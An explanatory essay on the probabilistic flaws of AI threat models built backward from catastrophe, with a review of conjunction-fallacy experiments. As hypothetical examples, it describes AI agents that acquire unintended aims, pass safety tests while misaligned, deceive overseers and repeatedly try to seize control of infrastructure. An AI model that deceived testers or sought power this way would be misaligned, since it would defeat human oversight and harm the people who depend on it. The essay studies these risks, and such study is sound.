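# How reasoning backward from a catastrophe distorts AI threat models

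## Threat models and the probability rules they rely on

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often write threat models, each a step-by-step account of how present conditions could lead to one particular harm, such as an engineered epidemic or the permanent loss of human control over AI systems. AI companies use threat models to choose what to test before they release a system, and researchers use them to decide which problems to work on. Some people also use them to estimate how probable a catastrophe is, which requires much more than a convincing story.

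### One story from both ends

Suppose that people have permanently lost control of their affairs to AI agents. Just before that, their attempts to take back control would have to fail. Those attempts would fail if the agents already ran the power grids, payment networks and supply chains, and nobody else could still run them. Companies and governments would hand over that much only to agents they trusted, so the agents must have passed their safety tests while misaligned, meaning that they pursued aims their developers and users did not intend. Agents could acquire such aims if developers trained them on imperfect measures of good behaviour, which developers do today.

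The story can also be told forward from the present. A company trains an AI agent to manage supply chains, using imperfect measures of good behaviour. The agent may learn roughly the aims the company intended, or it may learn others. If it learns others, safety tests may reveal them, and the company may then retrain the agent, shelve it or release it anyway. If the tests miss them, customers may give the agent minor jobs, keep staff who can do the work by hand, or come to depend on it. Customers who depend on it may suffer a damaging but local failure early on and reduce its role. Or there may be no warning, and people may be unable to take back control when they first try, though they may still manage it ten years later. One of these paths leads to the catastrophe that the first version started from.

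Both versions contain the same five steps: the agent acquires unintended aims, the tests miss them, people come to depend on the agent, they fail to take back control, and the loss of control is permanent. The forward version includes alternatives to each step, while the backward version has none because its author looked only for steps that lead to the next one.

A threat model's endpoint is the outcome at its end. Each step is a link, and an analyst judges a link on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. A route is a complete sequence of links from the present to the endpoint. In backward chaining, the analyst starts from a chosen endpoint and repeatedly asks what would have to come just before. In forward analysis, the analyst starts from the present and asks at each point what could happen next and how likely each possibility is.

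*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) lists deductive techniques such as fault trees, which start with a failure and trace its causes, and forward techniques such as event trees, which start with an event and trace its possible consequences. Analysts of complex systems often combine the two. Starting with the disaster is therefore legitimate, but it matters what the analyst does with the result.

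### What a threat model has to contain

In cybersecurity, the word "threat" implies an attacker, and some AI companies keep that sense. Meta, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), describes threat modelling as identifying how "threat actors" could use advanced AI to produce specific catastrophic outcomes, and then maps the causal pathways that could lead to them. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, prefers "risk modelling" because some AI risks have no clear attacker, and notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses the same term. AI safety researchers mostly say "threat model" whether or not there is an attacker. The supply-chain story is a threat model in their sense, even though nobody in it intends harm.

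In the talk slides *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Rohin Shah divides a threat model into two parts. A development model describes how artificial general intelligence (AGI) comes to exist, and a risk model describes how the AGI then leads to existential catastrophe. Shah uses "AGI" loosely to mean any powerful AI system.

Either part can be missing. In one familiar story, an AI system maximises some fixed measure of value and therefore seeks power, resources and its own survival. This is a risk model, and it suggests remedies, such as building systems that do not maximise. But it does not explain how anyone would come to build such a system, so Shah cannot say how likely one is. Shah also finds it plausible that AGI will arise from language models, but that story has no risk model, so it does not show what would avert the danger.

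Shah's own candidate has both parts. Neural networks learn many varied tasks and develop general skills. Then something in the world changes, such as a pandemic, and the system adapts competently and still has a large effect, but stops doing what people want. Ajeya Cotra's 2022 story also has both parts. The *Threat Model Literature Review*, by members of DeepMind's safety team, summarizes it: companies race to train a powerful model with human feedback and take only basic precautions, and the model learns to look safe while humans are in control and to seek power once their control slips.

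Shah insists that the development model and the risk model use the same notion of AGI. If the development model describes a system that predicts text and the risk model needs one that plans years ahead, the threat model contains an unstated step from one to the other, and someone has to judge how likely that step is too.

The endpoint needs to be defined with the same care. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three endpoints that writers often conflate. Extinction means that no living humans remain. Irreversible collapse means that humanity has permanently lost the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation, though people may survive. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic way of regaining it, though people may still be healthy and materially comfortable.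 An argument for one is not an argument for the others. In the supply-chain story, ten years without control would be terrible but would still fall short of the endpoint, so permanence is a separate step. Sienicki and Sienicki ask for a separate empirical or theoretical argument for each step in such a chain.

### Three rules of probability

The arithmetic that connects links, routes and endpoints is elementary. The numbers that follow are invented, except where a rule fixes them.

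The conjunction rule is the law that "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone or B alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call it perhaps the simplest and most basic qualitative law of probability. It holds because every future in which A and B both happen is also a future in which A happens. Suppose the chance that safety tests miss an agent's unintended aims is 0.4. Then the chance that the tests miss them and people come to depend on the agent is at most 0.4, however naturally the second event seems to follow from the first. Adding an event to a story can lower its probability or leave it unchanged. People often judge the longer story more probable anyway, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

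To get the actual probability of a sequence, and not just a ceiling on it, one needs the chain rule:

P(A,B,C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A,B)

P(B|A) is a conditional probability, the probability of B given that A has happened. Suppose the tests miss the agent's aims with probability 0.4, and people come to depend on the agent with probability 0.8 if the tests miss its aims and 0.3 if they catch them. The chance of a miss followed by dependence is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The overall chance of dependence is 0.32 + (0.6 × 0.3) = 0.5. Multiplying 0.4 by that overall figure instead of by 0.8 would give 0.2, which is more than a third too low. The chain rule requires the conditional probabilities, but it does not require the events to be independent, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out about their own formula.

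The probability of a chain of events falls quickly as links are added. If each of the five links in the supply-chain story has a conditional probability of 0.8, the whole story has a probability of 0.8^5, or about 0.33, so it probably does not happen even though each link is likely. Small disagreements about the links also compound. The whole story has a probability of about 0.59 if each link is given 0.9, and about 0.17 if each is given 0.7. Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI applies this multiplication rule to six claims.

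But 0.33 would be the probability of one route to the endpoint, and there are usually many. The *Threat Models (AI)* index page on LessWrong, a forum where many of these stories first appeared, lists dozens of posts, and a good number of them describe different routes.

When routes exclude one another, their probabilities simply add. Tversky and Kahneman give a homely case: the probability that the man in the next seat on a plane is unmarried equals the probability that he is a bachelor plus the probability that he is divorced or widowed. Routes to disempowerment rarely exclude one another so neatly. For independent routes one works out the chance that all of them fail and subtracts it from 1:

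P(at least one route) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

If three independent routes each have a 0.1 chance of succeeding, the chance that all fail is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.27. Adding the three probabilities gives 0.3, which is too high because it double-counts futures in which two routes succeed.

Independence matters a great deal here, unlike in the chain rule. Suppose all three routes require the same flaw in the standard training method, and the flaw has a probability of 0.2. If the flaw exists, each route succeeds with probability 0.5, independently of the others. If it doesn't, none succeeds. Each route still has an overall probability of 0.1, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now 0.2 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.175. If the routes always succeed or fail together, the chance is 0.1. Three routes at 0.1 each can therefore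 give the endpoint a probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, depending on how they overlap.

Leaving out a whole class of routes to an existential outcome is a more basic mistake. Sienicki and Sienicki split the probability of such an outcome into the probability of reaching it through a civilisation-scale catastrophe and the probability of reaching it without one, such as through a slow transfer of authority to machines. If the catastrophe has a probability of 0.1 and humanity avoids every existential endpoint in 70% of such cases, the catastrophe branch contributes 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. Treating 0.03 as the total assumes, without argument, that the other branch contributes nothing.

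Adding links to a route makes it less probable, but the endpoint becomes more probable as more routes lead to it. Ten independent routes with a probability of 0.05 each give the endpoint a probability of about 0.4. Someone can therefore consistently find every particular failure story far-fetched and the outcome they share quite likely, provided they have grounds for believing in the ten routes.

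### What people use failure stories for

How well a story has to hold up to this arithmetic depends on its purpose. Futures researchers have long sorted scenarios by purpose. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006) classifies them by whether the user needs to know what will happen, what can happen, or how someone could reach a predefined target. AI failure stories have three similar uses, except that the target is an outcome to avoid.

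Sometimes the aim is only to show that an outcome is possible. The research group AI Impacts started the *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), a collection of written AI futures, partly to check that abstract views about the future, especially extinction scenarios, have plausible concrete instances. One coherent route is enough for that purpose, even if it is improbable or its author found it by working backward, because a critic can refute it only by showing that some step could not happen. The supply-chain story is a fair reply to someone who holds that AI could never disempower humanity, even if the story has only a one in a thousand chance of happening.

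Threat models are also used to find where to intervene. According to the announcement of Shah's talk, *Rohin Shah at the SSC Online Meetup* (2021), a researcher with a good threat model can judge a piece of work by how much less likely it makes the scenario the model describes. A writer for Convergence Analysis, a group that studies existential risks, draws the steps from a hazardous discovery to a catastrophe and attaches possible interventions to each. Meta, more narrowly, tests whether its model could uniquely enable an essential part of a pathway to catastrophe. These uses don't require a probability for the whole chain, but they do require its links to be necessary to the catastrophe. In one example from Convergence Analysis, the military scientists who develop a pathogen also release it, so the dangerous knowledge never has to spread, and stricter publication norms would not have prevented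 the release.

The remaining use is to estimate how likely the endpoint is, and everything in the previous section applies to that estimate. It requires a conditional probability for every link, some account of the other routes to the endpoint, and some idea of how much the routes overlap. Adding detail to a story does not provide any of these. The diagrams from Convergence Analysis come with a notice that they were not designed to produce quantitative estimates of risk.

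In the 2022 paper *Clarifying AI X-risk*, members of DeepMind's safety team asked which threat model would most likely be responsible, given that misaligned AI had caused an existential catastrophe. They settled on one in which a misaligned system seeks power and deceives its overseers, and they correctly noted that their question was independent of how probable such a catastrophe is. Suppose a route accounts for 70% of the probability of catastrophe. The route has a probability of 0.35 if the probability of catastrophe is 0.5, but only 0.0035 if the probability of catastrophe is 0.005. The 70% is a good guide to which route deserves attention first, but it is easy to mistake for a forecast, and a reader who does so could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

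The dispute over backward chaining concerns this last use, estimating likelihood. Tversky and Kahneman accepted the use of scenarios to stimulate the imagination, establish that an outcome is feasible, or set bounds on a probability, but they warned about using scenarios as "a prime instrument for the assessment of probabilities". A story worked back from disempowerment may well expose a real gap in safety testing, and the developer should fix it whether the chance of disempowerment is one in three or one in three thousand.

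## How a story built backward from catastrophe goes wrong

In backward chaining, the author starts from the catastrophe and repeatedly asks what came just before, keeping one answer each time, until the chain reaches something that exists today. Someone, often not the author, then reads the chain from the present to the catastrophe and takes it for a forecast.

Sigmund Freud noticed in 1920 that tracing events backward feels very different from following them forward. When an analyst traces a patient's development back from its outcome, he wrote in a passage quoted by Marcus (1975), "the chain of events appears continuous" and the explanation seems complete. When the analyst follows the same premises forward, another result seems possible, and the analyst could have explained that one just as well. Nobody knows beforehand which of the competing influences will prove stronger, and people call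 them stronger only after they have prevailed. Freud and the psychologists who later ran experiments on hindsight were writing about outcomes that had already happened. Someone writing a threat model is explaining an outcome that may never happen, so the feeling of continuity is even weaker evidence.

A different error can enter at each stage of the construction, and some of them make the catastrophe look less likely than it is.

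### Judging a step by looking back from the disaster

An author who asks what must have come before the catastrophe has already assumed that it happens. The answer is therefore a judgment about P(step|catastrophe), the share of catastrophic futures that contain the step. A forecast needs the probability of the step as seen from the present, when the outcome is still unknown.

Suppose that step A is the release of a misaligned agent, and that it has a probability of 0.1. Catastrophe follows with probability 0.2 if A happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. (These numbers are invented, like the others in this section unless a source is named.) Out of 1,000 futures, 100 contain A, and 20 of those end in catastrophe. The other 900 do not contain A, and 9 of them end in catastrophe anyway. That makes 29 catastrophes, 20 of which come after A:

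P(A|catastrophe) = 20/29 ≈ 0.69

A is about 69% likely given that the disaster happened, but 10% likely as judged from the present. Both figures are correct, but using the first in a forecast that calls for the second overstates the risk. The route through A has a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Replacing 0.1 with 0.69 gives about 0.14, roughly seven times the correct figure.

The 69% doesn't measure how likely catastrophe is, and neither does a route's share of the probability of catastrophe. The 69% would be the same if catastrophe were a thousand times less likely both with A and without it.

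Reasoning backward from a catastrophe has the opposite effect on protective conditions, making them seem less likely than they are. The probability that A is absent is 90% looking forward but only 31% looking back. Someone who starts from the disaster will likewise underestimate how many regulators are competent and how many companies shelve faulty agents.

If a step must happen for the catastrophe to occur, then P(step|catastrophe) is 1, and by the conjunction rule the catastrophe cannot be more probable than the step. So if a necessary step is improbable, the catastrophe is improbable too. But readers of a finished story easily take "must" to mean that the step had to happen, and so probably will. Many steps in failure stories aren't necessary anyway. In the example, 9 of the 29 catastrophes happen without A.

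The psychologist Robyn Dawes wrote about a related mistake. Dawes (1999), in *A message from psychologists to economists*, criticised clinicians who took common complaints, such as eating disorders, as signs that a patient had grown up in a satanic cult. A very rare cause cannot explain more than a small share of a common complaint, because

P(A|B) ≤ P(A)/P(B)

The same limit applies to a single link in a threat model. Suppose safety tests miss an agent's unintended aims in 40% of futures, and agents deliberately deceive their testers in 4%. Deception can then be present in at most 0.04/0.4, or 10%, of the misses, so an author who blames deception for a miss will be wrong at least nine times in ten. The other misses will mostly have duller causes, such as a test that never covered the situation in which the agent misbehaved. Deception might well account for a larger share of the misses that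 end in catastrophe, since a deceptive agent is more dangerous than a badly tested one, but estimating that share again means reasoning backward from the catastrophe.

Dawes also offers a reason why people overlook such figures. They will accept a causal story about a single event even if nobody has shown that the supposed cause and effect generally go together, and they neglect statistics that don't fit into a story. People who are told that 90% of a town's taxis are blue, and that blue taxis therefore cause 90% of its accidents, often ignore this when judging whether a blue taxi was responsible for a particular hit-and-run, but they use the 90% if they hear that the blue company hires poor drivers and trains them badly. The forward probability of A is the kind of statistic people neglect, because a story in which A happens has no natural place for the 900 futures in which it doesn't.

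### Choosing the best-looking route

Several answers would usually work at each stage, and the author keeps one, often the one that seems most likely. This inflates the estimate even if the author is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed why for business decisions. Every estimate of an option's value contains some error, and overestimated options are more likely to have the highest estimate. The option with the highest estimate therefore turns out worse than estimated on average, even if the individual estimates are unbiased. If all the options are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by about 0.85 standard deviations with three options and by about two with thirty, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an explanation of the result on LessWrong.

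Now suppose that 20 mutually exclusive routes lead to the endpoint and that each has a true probability of 1%. An analyst estimates all 20 and typically errs by a factor of 3 in either direction, so that about two thirds of the estimates fall between 0.33% and 3%. (Statisticians call errors of this kind log-normal, because the logarithms of the estimates follow a normal distribution.) The highest of 20 normal draws lies on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the middle, and one standard deviation here is a factor of 3. The highest estimate will therefore be near

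1% × 3^1.87 ≈ 8%

Suppose a catastrophe could happen by any of 20 mutually exclusive routes, each with a probability of 1%, and an analyst who writes up one route puts its probability at 8%. The analyst has overstated that route's probability eightfold. The total probability of catastrophe is 20 × 1% = 20%, so a reader who treats the one story as the entire case for catastrophe, and therefore puts the chance of catastrophe at 8%, has understated it by more than half.

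Part of the eightfold error arises because estimates with log-normal errors are too high on average, even when their median is correct. If the analyst scales the estimates down until their average is correct, the highest is still near 4%.

Choosing link by link has a similar effect that is harder to notice. Suppose a story has five links, and for each one the author picks whichever of three equally likely candidates seems most likely, using probability estimates that are typically off by a factor of 1.5. The author will then overstate each link's probability by a factor of about 1.4. Few readers would object to an error of that size, but over five links the errors multiply to a factor of more than 5.

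Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction. The analyst starts with a prior, a view of how probable such routes usually are, and adjusts each estimate towards it, with less reliable estimates moving further. If the analyst expects the routes' probabilities to vary around 1%, typically by a factor of 3, and the estimates typically err by the same factor, the prior and the estimate deserve equal weight, so an estimate of 8% should come down to about 2.8%.

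Commenters on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that it is often unclear which prior to use. This is a serious difficulty for AI catastrophes, which have no past cases to base one on. Another commenter pointed out that the curse matters less when the options differ a lot. If one route had a true probability of 15% and the other 19 shared the remaining 5%, the highest estimate would probably belong to the right route and would need much less correction. So the size of the error depends on how the routes compare, which is also in dispute. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes both the structure of catastrophic AI scenarios and the values of their key parameters as contested.

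### Branches that drop out

A story built backward from a catastrophe has no alternatives to its steps, so it leaves out failed attempts, the moments when somebody noticed a problem, and how people responded.

The supply-chain story, for instance, contains one bid for control, and it works. Suppose that each time an agent tries to seize control, it succeeds with probability 0.1, fails unnoticed with probability 0.3, and fails and gets caught with probability 0.6. If its owners catch it, they shut it down for good. If nobody notices, it tries again. The chance that it ever succeeds is

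0.1/(0.1 + 0.6) ≈ 0.14

If an author forgets that people might catch the agent, the agent in the story keeps trying until it succeeds, and the estimate rises from 14% to 100%. Including detection but leaving out second attempts gives 10%, which is too low. Omitting branches can therefore raise or lower the estimate, but a story built backward mostly omits the branches in which the catastrophe doesn't happen.

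Catching a failure also changes the conditional probabilities of the later links in the story. Other companies may test their own agents for the same fault, and customers may keep staff who can do the work by hand. But it could also make things worse if the developer fixes only the visible symptom, announces that the problem is solved and wins back its customers' trust. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes event trees as including the successes and failures of safety systems and human operators, so the diagram at least has a place for these possibilities.

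Forecasts of disaster in general may underestimate how much people do when they see trouble coming, a tendency sometimes called sleepwalk bias. Marx expected that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a revolution. In the 1990s many people expected computers to fail when the year 2000 arrived, and programmers then spent years fixing the software. Some of these predictions were warnings about what would happen if nobody acted, but a forecast has to include the chance that people will act.

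Counterexamples are easy to find. Overfishing destroyed major fisheries that people could see declining, and coral reefs are dying after decades of warnings about the climate. Measuring the bias properly would require a representative sample of past warnings and their outcomes, which is hard to assemble. People are also less likely to respond if they cannot see the danger in time or cannot do much once they see it, and many AI failure stories assume one or the other. That assumption may be right, but it is a link in the story like any other, so the author has to argue for it and give it a probability.

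### Repairing the route and keeping the endpoint

Once the story is public, critics challenge its individual steps. One critic argues that newer safety tests would have detected the agent's unintended aims. The author replies that a company in a race would skip those tests. The critic says that the law requires them, and the author moves the company to a country without such a law. Each reply may be reasonable, but the author keeps the same catastrophe as the endpoint and often assigns it the same probability.

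Whether that is legitimate depends on what the probability was based on. In the example with 20 routes, ruling out one lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 20% to about 19%, so an author who had all 20 in mind can reasonably stay almost as worried as before. Similarly, a programmer who expects a thousand-line program to be full of bugs should feel only slightly better after finding none in the first ten lines.

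By contrast, an author whose 8% rested on a single story should drop nearly all of it if the story fails, until there is evidence for some other route. It would be a mistake to think up a replacement and give it the old story's probability. If the first story was the best the author could find, the replacement will usually be weaker.

A little algebra shows what an author gives up by never lowering the estimate. Write C for the catastrophe and L for one of the links:

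P(C) = P(L) × P(C|L) + P(not L) × P(C|not L)

An author who would keep the same estimate of catastrophe if a link in the story failed cannot count the link's success as evidence. The overall probability, P(C), is a weighted average of P(C|L), the probability if the link holds, and P(C|not L), the probability if it fails. If P(C|not L) equals P(C), then P(C|L) must equal P(C) as well. Step A from the earlier example does carry evidence, because the probability of catastrophe rises from 0.029 to 0.2 if A happens and falls to 0.01 if it doesn't.

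Critics have accused Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone, of making an unfalsifiable prediction, but someone who is sure that things will turn out well can also keep repairing their story whenever a step fails. They can say that if tests miss the agent's aims, customers will notice; if customers don't, regulators will step in; and if regulators fail, somebody will shut the agent down. This person has also chosen the ending first, but their repairs lower the estimated risk of catastrophe instead of raising it.

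### What working backward does well

These errors matter little to someone who wants to prevent a harm and doesn't need to say how likely it is, because breaking any one necessary step is enough to prevent it. Suppose a bomb is about to go off near some people. It helps to ask why the explosion would hurt anyone. Fragments would hit the people because they are close and nothing stands in the way, so one can move the people or put up a barrier. This is more useful than working back from the goal of a harmless bomb, which might lead one to conclude that somebody should learn bomb disposal, for which there is no time.

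Some alignment researchers treat arguments about AGI in the same way and speak of defusing them. Richard Ngo's argument for danger, for example, makes four claims: people will build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, those systems will pursue large-scale, long-term goals, the goals will not match what humans want, and the systems will then gain control of humanity's future. A researcher who asks why the second claim would be true might answer that training rewards systems for doing tasks well, and that pursuing goals helps with many tasks. That answer leads to questions researchers can work on, such as which tasks do not require goals. Predicting data may be one of those tasks.

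This use of backward chaining works well if AI would probably turn out fine apart from a few specific faults. If there are many ways for it to go wrong, blocking one of them achieves little, and it may be better to start from a good outcome and ask what that would require. A researcher can also block a step that was never the real source of danger. For example, someone persuaded by a story in which an AI system rewrites its own code to remove its constraints might spend years on safeguards against self-modification.

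Security planners also have good reason to start from the harm, since an attacker has a goal and looks for ways to reach it. Meta works back from catastrophic outcomes, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave it half marks for how precisely it defined its method. The paper suggested that Meta use event trees or fault trees to identify the individual steps of each pathway. Chin maps pathways from one illustrative scenario for each risk, and chose the term "risk pathway modeling" to make clear that the maps are not meant to quantify the risk.

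*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) reasons both forward and backward. Its forward analysis explores what might happen by following a feature of an AI system to a harm. For example, advanced reasoning could lead to the exploitation of a security flaw, which could disrupt critical infrastructure and harm society. Its backward analysis keeps the work tied to concrete harms by starting from known or newly identified ones and looking for what enabled or contributed to them. A planner who used only one direction could easily miss a route to harm that the other would have found.

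In the 1970s the energy analyst Amory Lovins proposed that planners describe a desirable energy future and work out which policies would lead there, instead of projecting current demand forward. John Robinson later called this backcasting, and futures researchers use the term for planning back from a chosen outcome. *Futures under glass: a recipe for people who hate to predict* (Robinson, 1990) proposes the method for scenarios that look 20 to 100 years ahead. *Back to the Future* (Damsø et al., 2014) recommends it for energy planning because removing carbon from the energy supply means working towards a target, and quotes a definition under which backcasting is not concerned with which futures are likely. Robinson wanted to compare how feasible different futures were and what they would involve, and noted that the method could also help people avoid futures they did not want.

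A threat model may look like a backcast, but almost everyone in it would work to stop the endpoint if they saw it coming. Planners who backcast a carbon-free energy system want to get there, and if others adopt the plan, they will work to make each step happen. Even for outcomes that people want, some Swedish researchers add an ordinary forecast to the backcast. If the forecast suggests that society will miss the target on its present course, they work backward to find out what would have to change.

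## Experiments on the conjunction fallacy

Readers can misjudge a threat model as easily as its author can, partly because a story often seems more probable to them as it gains detail. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. Most of the evidence for it goes back to experiments with more than 3,000 participants that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983. Psychologists have argued ever since about what those experiments measured.

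### From Linda to the forecasters

The best-known problem describes Linda, who is 31, single and very bright, studied philosophy, and as a student cared about social justice and joined anti-nuclear protests. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second answer was chosen by 85% of them, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The description had been written to fit a feminist and not a bank teller, and the students apparently judged how well each answer matched it. When Tversky and Kahneman mentioned only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the conjunction rule.

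Other experiments in the series resemble threat models much more closely. In July 1982 the two psychologists tested 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations would happen that year. The second group gave higher estimates. The psychologists found the same pattern with a question about oil, and with a question about a flood that they gave to 245 Canadian students.

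| Outcome in 1983 | Estimate for the outcome | Added cause | Estimate for cause and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes the flood | 3.1% |

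These are geometric means, which are less sensitive to a few very high answers than ordinary averages are. Mentioning the invasion of Poland more than tripled the estimate, but the size of that increase is only approximate because the forecasters had to choose from nine fixed answers. The lowest were "less than 0.01%", 0.1% and 0.5%. Neighbouring answers at that end of the scale differ by a factor of five or more, so the two groups were on average less than one step apart.

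Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the effect was smaller for oil because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of a price rise. A study about a crime found a similar effect. Students read about Mr P., a mild-mannered importer with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation, and ranked several possible findings by probability. One group's list included the statement that he had killed an employee, while the other group's version added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police. The killing was ranked above the possibility that Mr P. was a drug addict by 23% of the first group and 50% of the second, even though the added motive rules out killings in revenge or self-defence.

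In the psychologists' experience, adding a motive makes an act seem more likely when the motive explains the act well, seems fairly likely in itself, and would not have occurred to the reader unprompted. An author who works backward from a catastrophe and asks why each stage would happen is looking for details of this kind.

### Why a cause makes an outcome seem likelier

To use invented figures, suppose a forecaster in 1982 gives a Russian invasion of Poland a 1% chance and thinks relations would break down in 30% of such cases. The probability of an invasion followed by a breakdown is then 0.3%. But people most naturally ask how likely a breakdown would be if Russia invaded, and that probability is 30%, a hundred times higher. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that this conditional probability, P(effect|cause), acts as an anchor, which raises people's estimates even though they don't mistake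 it for the answer.

One experiment tested whether people commit the conjunction fallacy because they answer a conditional question instead of the one asked. It asked students about a health survey of men in British Columbia. Of 147 students, 65% gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. Those who made this error estimated the first percentage at 45% on average. A separate group answered the conditional question, estimating what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, and gave an average of 59%. The students who made the error therefore gave lower estimates than they would have if they had simply answered the conditional question.

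Breaking the causal link reduced the error. When students chose the more probable of "Mr F. has had a heart attack" and "Mr F. has had a heart attack and is over 55", 58% chose the second. When the man over 55 was instead a different person, Mr G., the figure fell to 29%.

Such details are usually both probable and supported by the rest of the story, and later experiments separated these two properties. Katya Tentori's review *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* describes an experiment about a person with a degree in violin performance. Participants judged which of three statements was most probable: the person is an expert mountaineer, an expert mountaineer who gives music lessons, or an expert mountaineer who owns an umbrella. They knew that more people own umbrellas than give music lessons. Yet 83% of those who committed the fallacy chose the music lessons,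 which the violin degree supports.

A similar contrast would apply to the story about the supply-chain agent. Adding that the agent runs in a data centre, which is nearly certain, would not make the story more convincing. Adding that its developer cut safety testing short because a rival was about to release a similar product would make it more convincing, although that is much less certain. Tentori also reports that people judge how strongly evidence supports a claim more accurately than they judge the claim's probability. A reader may therefore correctly sense that the steps of a threat model fit together but still have no good idea how likely they are to happen.

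### Two warnings and some remedies

One of the two reasons Tversky and Kahneman gave for distrusting scenarios as a way to assess probability is the conjunction fallacy. A lawyer who guesses at an unknown motive or method may strengthen a case by making it more coherent, although the guesses can only lower its probability.

Scenarios also tend to make people rate a plan's success as more likely than an equally probable failure. A scenario makes it easy to imagine a plan succeeding through a series of likely steps. It is harder to imagine a careful plan failing, because it could fail in many ways, each of them unlikely.

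This bias can make the risk from AI seem too high or too low, depending on whose plan the story follows. A misaligned agent's long plan to take control will seem too likely to succeed, but so will a developer's long plan to keep the agent under control, if every safeguard in that plan has to work.

Small changes to the health-survey question made students much more accurate. The error rate fell from 65% to 31% when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55. It fell to 25% when the question was about 100 men and students gave numbers instead of percentages. With both changes, it was 11%.

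The error was harder to eliminate in the Linda problem. When the psychologists spelled out that the bank teller might or might not be a feminist, 57% of students still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did better, with 36% making the error. But training helped only when the format made the two statements easy to compare. When separate groups judged the bank teller and the feminist bank teller, doctoral students in decision science gave much the same rankings as undergraduates.

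Readers usually encounter threat models in that less helpful way. Someone who reads about the supply-chain agent sees the whole story but isn't asked how likely permanent loss of control is by any route. An author can ask for the probabilities of both the story and the outcome, and can ask readers to imagine 1,000 possible futures and say how many contain each step. The second remedy may work less well for AI than for heart attacks, because readers have to imagine the futures, whereas the men in a health survey exist and could be counted.

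### Did people understand the question?

In everyday language, "probable" can mean plausible or believable. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argued that most people understand it in some such sense when they read about Linda. They assume that the experimenter's description of her matters, which it hardly would if the question were only about whether one set contains another. On this account, people who choose the feminist bank teller are sensibly answering a question that the experimenter did not mean to ask.

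To test this, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 made the conjunction error. They then asked the students to explain "probability" to an imaginary person who did not know the word. Only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical. In another study, some students first rated how typical Linda was of each group, so they had already used the description before they judged probability. Their error rate was 59%, against 88% for students who had not rated typicality. Among students who thought aloud, the rates were 27% and 82%, a larger drop that Hertwig and Gigerenzer could not explain. When 20 students estimated how many women like Linda fitted each description, none made the error.

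This is good evidence that ambiguous wording inflates the famous figures for Linda. Ambiguous wording does much less to explain the results from Istanbul, where the forecasters answered in percentages. Readers of the Linda problem may also take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, but a similar misreading was not possible in Istanbul. As Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in his 2007 essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, each group of forecasters saw only one statement, so nobody could have taken "suspension" to mean suspension without an invasion.

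A bet can test for the fallacy without using the word "probable". Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if a sequence they had chosen turned up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green in front, so it could never appear without the shorter one. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% bet on the longer sequence, apparently because its mix of colours looked more like the die's.

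Later researchers also controlled for the meaning of "and". Sides, Osherson and colleagues (2002), in *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy*, used unambiguous statements and found as many errors when people bet as when they judged probabilities. Bonini, Tentori and Osherson, in *A Different Conjunction Fallacy* (2004), still found frequent errors with bets worded to prevent both misreadings. According to *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, the instructions in that study reminded people that both events had to happen to win. Tentori concludes that the original rates were somewhat too high, but that a suitable, carefully worded problem can still produce the error in more than half of judgments.

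### What replications found

In 2001 Hertwig and Kahneman ran experiments together, with a third psychologist as arbiter, to settle whether the effect disappears when people estimate numbers instead of probabilities. The results were mixed. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) repeated the main design with 1,032 people, following an analysis plan published in advance. Each participant answered only one question about Linda. On average, participants estimated that 9.9 of 100 people like her were bank tellers, while those asked about bank tellers and feminists estimated 18.8. Changing the wording to "bank tellers and are feminists", which should rule out a loose reading of "and", made no real difference.

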